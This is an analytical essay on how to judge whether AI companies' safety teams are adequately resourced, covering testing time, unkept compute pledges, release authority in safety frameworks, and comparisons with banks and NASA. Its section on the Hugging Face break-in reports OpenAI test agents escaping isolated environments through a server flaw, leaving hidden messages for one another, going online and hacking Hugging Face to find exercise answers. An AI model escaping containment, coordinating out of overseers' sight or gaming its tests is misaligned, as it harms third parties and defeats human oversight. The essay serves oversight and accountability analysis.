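Whether a team is understaffed depends on its workload, so even an accurate headcount is not enough to tell. Twelve testers may be plenty for a company that releases one model a year but far too few for one that releases a model every month.

A simple measure of the time available is:

staff-days per release = testers × working days of testing / models in testing at once

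Suppose a company has 12 testers and releases four models a year, each after 20 working days of testing. Each release gets 240 staff-days of testing. If the company doubles its releases to eight a year and halves the testing time to 10 days, the team still does 960 staff-days of testing a year, but each release gets only 120. If it tests two models in the same 10 days, each gets 60.

The real loss is probably larger. Testers need time to get access, adapt their tests to the new model and fix whatever breaks. If that takes four days however long the testing period is, the time left for actual testing falls faster than the total:

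| | Four releases, 20 days each | Eight releases, 10 days each | Eight releases, two at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Staff-days per release | 240 | 120 | 60 |
| Staff-days after four days of preparation | 192 | 72 | 36 |

The headcount is 12 in every column. In the second case, the company could hire six more testers, announce that it had expanded the team by 50%, and still have only 108 staff-days of testing per release. It would need 32 testers in total to get back to 192.

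Even 32 might not be enough, because some work has to happen in order. If a safeguard fails a test, engineers have to repair it before anyone can test it again, and a larger team can't speed that up much. So it's worth reporting calendar days as well as staff-days.

Staff-days per release is an imperfect measure. AI tools can do a growing share of testing, so one staff-day in 2026 may cover what several did in 2024. A minor update also needs less testing than a new model. If the team is waiting for compute, extra people won't help. The measure is most useful for comparing similar releases by the same company over a year or two.

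Outsiders can easily find release dates but can rarely find out when testing started. Companies could fix this by adding two dates and the number of testers to each system card, which would reveal nothing of commercial value.

### Evidence that the load has grown

Without those figures, the evidence is mostly what people in the industry have said. The testers who complained to Axios in July 2026 about having less time with models sometimes got days instead of weeks. They also said they often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside testers higher limits than ordinary users when needed, but still capped their use.

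Most of the people Axios quotes work for outside organisations that test models for the companies. Their experience is only indirect evidence about the companies' own teams, which may start earlier and have better access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, pointed out that companies give outsiders access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". A company might give them only three days because it is in a hurry, or because it doesn't much want to know what they would find with more time.

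The clearest statement from inside a company comes from Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief. In a July 2026 memo to staff, which WIRED saw, he wrote that demands on safety were increasing, that the company was training models much faster, and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". Chen was explaining a reorganisation and may have had reason to stress the difficulties, but a senior executive is unlikely to invent a heavier workload for the safety teams, and his account agrees with what outside testers have said. He gave no figures, so the memo doesn't show how much time each release lost. He also called the result a coordination problem, which more staff might not solve.

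### The Hugging Face break-in

The risks of hurried testing became a public issue in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could hack. It used 898 exercises and weaker safeguards than it applies to public products. The models ran as agents in isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access. They found flaws in a shared software server, used it to leave messages for one another, and got online through it. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to the exercises.

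The agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and Hugging Face disclosed an attack on July 16. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on July 20, a day after an internal security alert. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treats this delay as one of the main findings.

In late May, an internal team had noticed that an agent was using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents overloaded the server and it failed. Security staff responded by removing exposed credentials and rebuilding the server, which also erased the messages. The leaders responsible didn't know what the internal team had seen in May. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that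 the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

So far the story fits a staff shortage quite well. Busy people saw something odd, had no time to work out what it meant, and moved on to the next test. But it would look much the same if the company had plenty of staff and nobody was responsible for passing on their findings.

A later report makes it less likely that a staff shortage was the whole explanation. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had emailed top executives about security months before the break-in. The executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees had found a problem and told the right people, so a lack of staff doesn't explain why the company carried on. This is only one dispute,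 though, and even a company that usually listens will sometimes overrule a warning that proves correct.

Staff-days per release also leaves out models like the one mainly responsible for the break-in, an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued at the time that a dangerous model could now do harm during training or internal tests, before any release. Where possible, an observer should therefore count every powerful model that a company trains or uses internally. This makes the workload larger than the list of public releases suggests, and harder to see.

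### What a shortage leaves open

Suppose an observer thinks a team is equally likely to be adequate, understaffed or decorative, and then learns that staff-days per release have halved. If the observer puts the probability of such a fall at 0.2 for an adequate team and 0.6 for each of the other two kinds, the probability that the team is adequate drops from 33% to 14%. The probabilities that it is understaffed and that it is decorative each rise to 43%.

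Good figures on staff and testing time can establish a shortage, but not whether anyone would act on the team's findings if it had more of both. With two or three safety staff, xAI could not have tested its models thoroughly even if Musk had followed all their advice. OpenAI had perhaps 200 safety staff, and the two employees who warned its executives would probably have got the same answer if it had employed 400.

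## Check promised budgets and computing power against what arrived

A safety team with enough people can still be unable to do its work if it lacks compute. Suppose an alignment researcher suspects that a training method makes models deceptive. To test this, they have to train several models with the method and several without it, which may take a lot of chips for weeks. Without those chips, they can only run the experiment on models that may be too small to show the problem.

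Promised resources can be worth far more than a team's salaries. The compute that OpenAI promised its Superalignment effort in 2023 was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. The team had about 25 people left when OpenAI disbanded it. For a team of that size, a billion dollars over four years is $10 million per person per year.

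Some safety work, such as investigating abusive accounts, needs little compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A small share of compute is therefore not proof of neglect. It matters more whether the team got what it asked for or what the company promised.

### How a company divides its chips

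*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that splits its compute among research on making models more capable, safety research, and serving customers. The company has a limited number of chips at any given moment, so giving safety more compute either delays the next model or leaves less for customers.

OpenAI's executives reviewed its computing budget every quarter, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a report for Fortune (Kahn, 2024). Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. Under this system, a safety team has to compete for chips several times a year, often against teams whose work brings in revenue. A public pledge helps the safety team only if someone insists on it during those reviews.

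### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

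The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in a newsletter that the team had "20% of OpenAI's compute". OpenAI promised less than that, though its announcement is naturally read that way. The phrase "secured to date" limited the promise to 20% of the computing power the company had in July 2023, excluding everything it bought later.

The wording left other things open too:

| Term | What OpenAI wrote | What it left open |
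|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date" | Whether this included chips on order or rented from others |
| Period | "Over the next four years" | How much would arrive each year |
| Recipient | The problem of superintelligence alignment | How much would go to the Superalignment team |
| Hardware | Nothing | Whether the chips would be new or old |
| Checking | Nothing | Who would measure the amount and report it |

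It can be unclear what total a promised percentage of compute refers to. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers mostly rent. A company could shrink a 20% pledge by counting only the chips it was already using.

The period matters even more. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023 (an invented number). The most generous reading gives the work 2,000 chips for all four years, the second gives it 500, and the last might give it 100 for three years and 1,700 in the fourth.

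Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1% in its first year and still claimed to be on schedule, and nobody could have disproved it until 2027. Late compute is also less useful, because researchers need time to learn from one experiment before they design the next, and the models they are trying to make safe keep improving. For similar reasons, the safety compute taken from customers comes early in Gan's baseline case.

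OpenAI also expected "many teams to contribute", so it could fairly argue that work elsewhere in the company counted towards the 20%. But if the Superalignment team received 1–2%, as people close to it later said, other teams would have had to use the other 18–19% on the same problem. That seems very unlikely, given that OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet".

### What the team received

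About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never came close to providing 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and for flex compute. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, usually told the team about the rejections, but others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

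Almost two years later, in a New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

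The two reports support each other, but some of The New Yorker's four sources may also be among Fortune's six, since only about 25 people were left on the team at the end. Most of the sources were anonymous, and people whose project has been cancelled have reason to be bitter. Still, the accounts are specific, and Leike told part of the story under his own name.

OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it was reserving better hardware for work that made money, but Mowshowitz's excerpts contain no denial of the 1–2% figure. According to Tech Brew's summary of the same investigation, when the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." The remark is embarrassing, but one representative's confused answer is poor evidence of how the company allocates its compute.

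### Twenty per cent of what?

Receiving 1–2% instead of 20% is a ten- to twentyfold shortfall only if both percentages refer to the same stock of chips. The pledge was a share of the stock in July 2023. The later figure was a share of "the company's compute", which probably means the growing stock the company had while the team existed.

If the stock had doubled by the time someone measured the team's share, 2% of the larger stock would equal 4% of the July 2023 stock. The table shows the size of this effect.

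| Company's compute compared with July 2023 | What 1–2% of it equals, as a share of the July 2023 stock | Shortfall if the promise was 20% each year | Shortfall if it was 5% each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1–2% | 10 to 20 times | 2.5 to 5 times |
| Twice as much | 2–4% | 5 to 10 times | 1.3 to 2.5 times |
| Three times as much | 3–6% | 3.3 to 6.7 times | At most 1.7 times |

In the bottom right cell, the shortfall almost disappears. The team lasted only about ten months, so a tripling is at the high end of what could have happened. In most cells OpenAI fell well short, and Murati's answer to Leike suggests she thought so too. But an observer who quotes "ten to twenty times" should say which reading that figure assumes.

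Growth also has the opposite effect, making a promise that a company keeps in full look tiny. Suppose OpenAI had set aside 2,000 of its 10,000 chips for the whole four years, and its total then tripled every year:

| Years after the pledge | Company's chips | Chips for alignment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 1 | 30,000 | 2,000 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 90,000 | 2,000 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 270,000 | 2,000 | 0.74% |

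If OpenAI's compute triples each year, the share falls to less than 1% after three years (20% divided by 27). The tripling is assumed, but there is evidence of fast growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier, so its compute was growing faster than the world's. Even if it only doubled each year, the share would fall to 2.5% after three years.

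Old hardware reduces the real amount further. Suppose a team gets 200 of a company's 10,000 chips, and the other 9,800 are newer and three times as fast. The team has 2% of the chips but only about 0.7% of the computing power. Old chips often have less memory too, which can rule out experiments on the largest models no matter how long the researchers will wait.

A pledge that outsiders could check might read: "Each quarter, we will devote at least 5% of all our computing work to safety research, on the same mix of chips we use for training, and an outside auditor will publish the amount." This share is smaller than 20%, but the amount of computing grows with the company and the pledge's meaning is clear.

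### Spending after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI made its next large commitment of compute to safety after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In mid-August, the company said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It had also moved resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (TIME, 2026).

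At the end of September, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026).

If OpenAI's compute had tripled every year since 2023, 5–10% of it would be 13,500 to 27,000 of the hypothetical chips, or about 7 to 14 times the 2,000 in the most generous reading of the old pledge. Chen was defending his company's record, and his range is wide, but it is a much larger commitment than the one OpenAI failed to deliver.

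The shift may not have done much for alignment research, though. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that its new monitoring added about a fifth to the compute it needed. That 20% applies only to the work OpenAI monitors and is unrelated to the 20% promised in 2023. Suppose 40 of every 100 chips run monitored work. Monitoring then takes another 8 chips, which is within Chen's range of 5 to 10, so it could account for the entire shift. Monitoring does reduce harm, but it would not let alignment researchers run any more experiments.

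The employees who warned OpenAI executives before the break-in had complained about poor monitoring of models during training, Newsroom America notes. OpenAI now monitors all its training runs, Chen says. The company didn't find the compute for this when its employees raised the problem, but did within about ten weeks of learning that its agents were responsible for the break-in.

The break-in may have convinced executives that the danger was real, which would be an innocent explanation. Even so, the episode is better evidence that OpenAI will commit resources to safety after a public disaster than that its safety staff can secure them beforehand. It will be useful to check whether the 5–10% is still in place once training is back to full speed and press coverage has faded.

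### Anthropic's figure of 6%

Of these companies, Anthropic has published the clearest figure. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Anthropic's 6% isn't directly comparable to the 1–2% that OpenAI gave the Superalignment team. Anthropic's figure is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. If research and development took half of the company's compute, the 6% would be 3% of the total. The figure also covers all of Anthropic's safety work, while OpenAI's 1–2% went to one team among several. And it describes a single week, which could be unusual if a large experiment was running.

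The 6% will be more useful as a baseline. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures. If they use the same definition every quarter, readers can see whether safety's share shrinks as the company grows. There seems to be no comparable figure for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

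### Share prospectuses and tax filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish a prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them. A figure for safety spending would therefore be more trustworthy in a prospectus than in a blog post. But US rules require only a total for research and development, so a company does not have to separate safety spending from spending on making its models more capable.

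The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on October 26, 2026, describes the company's structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety, and its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI. The cover gives no figures for safety staff, spending or compute. A statement of purpose is a promise about priorities, so it should barely change an observer's estimate of whether the safety team is understaffed or decorative.

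Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thinks the company is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". That is one commentator's judgment, but Anthropic may spend more on safety than it suggests, since a company seeking investors has an obvious reason to sound thrifty. Still, it has told the public that safety comes first and told investors something more reassuring, and only its spending can show which description is more accurate.

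The filing is more helpful on what Anthropic can afford. By Mowshowitz's account, the company has about $131 billion on hand and has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute. A request from its safety researchers for $80 million worth of chips would be 0.01% of those commitments.

Tax filings are weaker evidence. American nonprofits, including the OpenAI Foundation, describe their main activities in an annual return. If safety disappears from that description, the reason is worth asking about, but a word is easy to add or delete. The foundation's return is also the wrong place to look for a compute budget, because the for-profit company pays for the chips and the foundation owns only about a quarter of that company.

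### Did other teams get their chips?

Whether OpenAI's refusals count against it depends on how often it refused other teams. If executives turned down 80% of requests from both the safety team and the teams building new models, the company was short of chips, and the refusals fit an understaffed safety team about as well as a decorative one. If they turned down 80% of the safety team's requests but only 20% of the other teams', the company had chips and preferred to use them elsewhere. Kahn gives no refusal rate for OpenAI's other teams, which is the biggest gap in the case against the company.

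These refusal rates can be misleading. A team that asks for 5,000 chips will be refused more often than one that asks for 50, so it's better to compare the share of requested compute that each team received. Teams also stop asking. After Murati told Leike to drop the subject, he might reasonably have sent fewer requests, and the refusal rate could have fallen while the shortage got worse.

It also helps to know how the team's allocation changed, in both amount and share, as the company grew richer. If a company triples its compute and its safety team goes from 200 chips to 300, the team has 50% more to work with but half its former share. That may be fine for researchers who study small models, but it is a serious problem for those who have to test the largest ones, because their costs rise with every new model.

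The team's access to compute at OpenAI seems to have got worse over time. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems grew after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove chief executive Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. Sutskever then stopped working at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The first account implies that the team's resources depended on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues, and the second that OpenAI never funded the pledge at all. A company that wanted the team's results would be unlikely to let either happen.

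The leadership clearly knew about the shortage, because its members were refusing the requests. The company's much faster response in 2026 suggests that ten months was also long enough to reassign chips. It remains unknown whether OpenAI could have spared 20% in 2023 without crippling its other work. Murati may have been right that it couldn't. In that case, OpenAI had recruited researchers with a promise that its own chief technology officer considered unrealistic. Leike later told The New Yorker that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

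## Check who can stop a release on paper

A safety team with enough people and chips may find a serious problem, but the company may still release the model. Whether the team can prevent that depends partly on who has release authority, the power to delay, restrict or stop a model's training or release. Most large AI companies say something about this in their safety frameworks, often near the end. These frameworks are public, unlike staff lists and computing budgets.

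A reader can skip most of the framework and look for the answers to five questions:

1. Who recommends whether to release the model?
2. Who decides?
3. Who can overrule that decision?
4. Whom must the company tell about the test results and the decision, and when?
5. Who can dismiss the person who objects?

The timing in the fourth question matters because a board that hears about a dispute after launch can only withdraw a model people are already using. The fifth question is easy to overlook because frameworks rarely cover employment. The best clues are who appoints the safety advisers, how long they serve, and whether the company promises not to retaliate against them.

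The verbs in a framework also matter. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared two versions of xAI's framework and found that the company had replaced "would" with "may" throughout its commitments. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August it wrote only that it "may" do so. The word "may" can still give someone a power to use at their discretion, but it hardly obliges the company to do anything.

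The last thing to check is which models the rules cover. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that AI companies will use their most advanced models internally first, perhaps for months, and may never release them. Authority over public releases doesn't cover this internal use unless the framework extends it.

### Working through OpenAI's framework

The relevant part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, is a one-page appendix on decision-making.

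The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, makes recommendations about releases. Before a launch, testers send it a report on what the model can do. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the group also gets a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose something else. OpenAI asks it to keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks.

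The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains, so the group's members can't stop a release by voting against it. They can't stop one by withholding their advice either, because OpenAI says its leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster".

OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions or require a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on this committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024 but had left by September, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* described it as an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. Altman's departure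 from the committee is an improvement, since a chief executive can hardly be an independent check on his own decisions.

OpenAI promised in the same update that its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. But if the Safety Advisory Group objects and the chief executive overrules it, the appendix doesn't specifically require anyone to tell the board about the disagreement. The directors can ask for that information, but they have to know to ask. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but its list of disclosures doesn't include the group's recommendation. Employees can request a summary of that recommendation, with some exceptions for sensitive information.

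The leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, for one-year terms. The company says rotation brings fresh perspectives, which is sensible, but it also means that a member who keeps recommending delays could be gone within a year without being dismissed. Outsiders probably wouldn't notice, because OpenAI named the chair in 2025, Sandhini Agarwal, but not the other members.

The Safety Advisory Group does have one power of its own, which is the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This could matter a great deal for internal models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because the framework covers agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance in capability.

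OpenAI was still relying on this arrangement in 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, refers readers to the same appendix. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement yet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, uses the existing framework to classify the company's Astra model as having "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

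The leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, after hearing the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Whoever decides on releases can therefore change the rules for those decisions.

### Anthropic and the rest

Anthropic gives its safety officer a share in release decisions. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, which Stelling and colleagues examined, reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose duties included approving training and release decisions. The officer also had to make sure the work had enough resources. The two then shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors.

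Anthropic also promised that staff could report breaches of its policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and it committed to protecting them from retaliation. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to the board. These rules help an engineer who thinks the company has broken its policy, but they don't obviously help a Responsible Scaling Officer who refuses to approve a launch.

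The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Anthropic describes its governance commitments as similar to those in the previous policy, so the roles above are a reasonable guide, though anyone judging a particular release should check them against the new text. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains an addition that strengthens the board's role. The board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic goes ahead partly because a model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

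The 2026 policy also dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. The company argues that pausing alone could let less careful developers set the pace. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. With the earlier commitment gone, a person with the authority to stop a release has fewer written rules to cite.

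The table gives the answers for six companies. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI rely on Stelling and colleagues, who scored versions from before February 2026. "Unclear" means they reported little or no description.

| Company and version | Recommends | Decides | Can overrule | Company must tell | Position of objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board | Board's safety committee | Leadership appoints the group each year |
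| Anthropic, May 2025, with a February 2026 change | Staff, through written reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must approve some decisions | Board and trust | Anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation |
| Google DeepMind, before February 2026 | Unclear | Governance bodies it does not name | Unclear | Aims to tell governments of some serious risks | Unclear |
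| Meta, before February 2026 | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft, before February 2026 | Unclear | Designated senior executives | Unclear | The public, in summary | Anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation |
| xAI, August 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Whistleblower protection |

An "unclear" doesn't prove that nobody can stop a release. Google, Meta and Microsoft are large listed companies, and some of their lawyers, auditors and board committees may well have power over AI releases that the frameworks don't mention. But a safety tester at one of these companies couldn't learn from the framework where to escalate an objection.

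### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI made the fullest comparison, scoring twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Scores run from 0% for a criterion the framework doesn't mention to 100% for one it covers to the highest standard. Commitments worded with "may" score lower than those worded with "will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

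Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard of comparison was nuclear power, which has had decades to develop its methods.

On governance, ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. They did much worse on who could challenge that decision:

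| Company | Board oversight | Executive risk officer | Challenge to management | Internal audit | All governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 25% | 10% or less | 50% | 25% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 16% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 25% | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 12% |

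Only three of the twelve companies scored above 10% for oversight by a board risk committee. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, though it only mentioned that its ordinary corporate audits covered the framework. OpenAI has a board committee with clear powers but no senior executive for risk, while Anthropic has such an executive but no dedicated board committee.

The median company scores 20% on governance, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every governance criterion would score 75%. That gap is wider than for any other group of criteria. Board risk committees and internal auditors are well established, so it is hard to blame the low scores on immature science.

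Stelling and colleagues stress that their study scores what companies commit to, not what they do, so a company might behave better or worse than its framework suggests. xAI, for example, had committed to share its evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a short report on the model's testing. The study also ranks Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrow focus on the commitments in companies' frameworks. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and the study discloses this conflict of interest.

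A strong framework should therefore change an observer's view only a little. Suppose 70% of companies with understaffed teams give the board written power to reverse a release, and 50% of companies with decorative teams do the same because writing it down is easy. Finding such a clause would raise the probability that a team is understaffed rather than decorative from 50% to 58%. The clause would deserve more weight if formal power tended to change what organisations do, and some evidence from banking suggests that it does.

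### Risk officers at US banks

Before the 2008 financial crisis, nearly every large American bank had staff whose job was to limit its risks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) examines whether the banks that gave these staff more standing came through the crisis better.

They went through the public filings of more than 70 large US bank holding companies and built a "risk management index" from facts such as these:

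- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer of the bank
- whether they were among its five highest-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with banking experience
- how often that committee met

The list includes pay because it is a rough guide to influence. If a risk officer earns a small fraction of what the chief executive does, traders and lenders will probably guess that the risk officer's opinion counts for less. Ellul and Yerramilli combined the measures using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights each measure by how closely it varies with the others, so they didn't have to decide for themselves whether pay matters more than meetings.

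Banks with a higher index before the crisis had a smaller share of bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was followed by lower tail risk in the next.

Cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid bad loans, so the officer could be a result of the bank's caution rather than its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical controls and several further tests to reduce this problem, but they could not assign risk officers to banks at random. The problem matters less to an outside observer than to a bank regulator, because a senior, well-paid safety officer is a useful sign even if it shows only that the company takes risk seriously.

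The finding partly applies to AI companies. In both industries, someone who gains nothing from the next sale has to argue with people who do, and rank and access to the board probably help in similar ways. An observer could adapt most of the index by asking whether the head of safety is on the executive team, reports to the chief executive, and is supported by a board committee with relevant expertise. OpenAI would do well on the last question because of Kolter. Pay is harder to check because most private companies don't publish it.

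A bank's risk officer can show the board decades of data on how often borrowers default. An AI safety officer may have only a worrying test result and no agreement about what it means, so the same rank could give the safety officer less influence. Regulators also gave the banks' risk officers some backing. Half a dozen AI companies are also too few for the statistics that a sample of 70 banks allows.

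### NASA's safety organisation

The Space Shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that the way NASA was organised had contributed to the disaster as much as the foam had.

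NASA had plenty of safety offices, but the Columbia investigators objected that the Shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. The safety office at headquarters set policy but had no direct authority over the programme's safety staff. During Columbia's flight, safety representatives attended the key meetings but accepted the conclusions without challenging them.

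The investigators recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct authority over the programme's safety staff. They also wanted a separate engineering authority that would own the technical requirements, decide on every exception to them, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

At OpenAI, the chief executive accepts the remaining risk of a release and is also responsible for the company's schedule and revenue, which is close to the combination the investigators wanted NASA to break up. The comparison is imperfect because NASA had detailed engineering requirements, so everyone could tell when a manager was asking for an exception. AI companies often define their thresholds with words like "severe" or "significant", so an executive who wants to launch can argue that the model hasn't crossed one.

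The report also covers a single accident, and its investigators knew the outcome. Investigators who look for organisational faults after a disaster will usually find some, and agencies that never had a disaster may have similar faults. The report explains how safety staff can be present and powerless, but it can't show how often that leads to harm. The bank study is better evidence on that.

### Where safety staff should report

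Many people conclude from cases like Columbia that safety staff should report separately from the people who build the product, so that their pay, promotion and budget don't depend on a manager who is trying to launch. Internal audit, which answers to the board, is the purest version of this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) describes it as standard at listed companies and free, by design, to look at almost anything.

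Gomez and colleagues warn that independent audits of the models themselves need scarce specialists, slow down releases, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing governance, meaning who has the right to decide and whether objections get through, is much cheaper and barely interferes with development. So even a company that can't spare the experts to repeat its safety tests could have someone check whether the Safety Advisory Group's objections reached the board.

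The argument for putting safety staff inside research is that they can influence a model earlier. A safety researcher who works with the people training a model can suggest a different method in the first week, when switching is easy. A separate reviewer may not see the model until two weeks before launch, when any serious objection is hard to act on and the pressure to dismiss it is greatest. Safety staff inside research may also find it easier to get chips and hear about problems informally. OpenAI moved in this direction when it put its safety and research teams under one executive in July 2026.

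The Columbia report also gives some support to this side. It criticized NASA's system safety engineering as cut off from mainstream engineering and too weak to affect the shuttle's design. A department can be so independent that other teams have no need to talk to it.

The weakness of integration is that disagreements may end too early. A head of research who is responsible for both safety and speed can settle a dispute between the two in a private meeting, and the board will never learn of it. Even a sincere manager would be judging a dispute in which they are also a party.

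The Hugging Face break-in doesn't settle the matter. Closer integration might have brought the early warning signs to the leaders responsible, but employees did reach top executives by email. They needed someone with the power to slow the tests down.

A company can do both, with most safety staff inside research and a small separate group that can go to the board. For models that companies use internally, Stix and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, with a technical team to monitor the models and an oversight board to supervise decisions. The design is sensible, but the separate group has to be able to understand the technical work, or it will approve whatever the safety staff inside research recommend.

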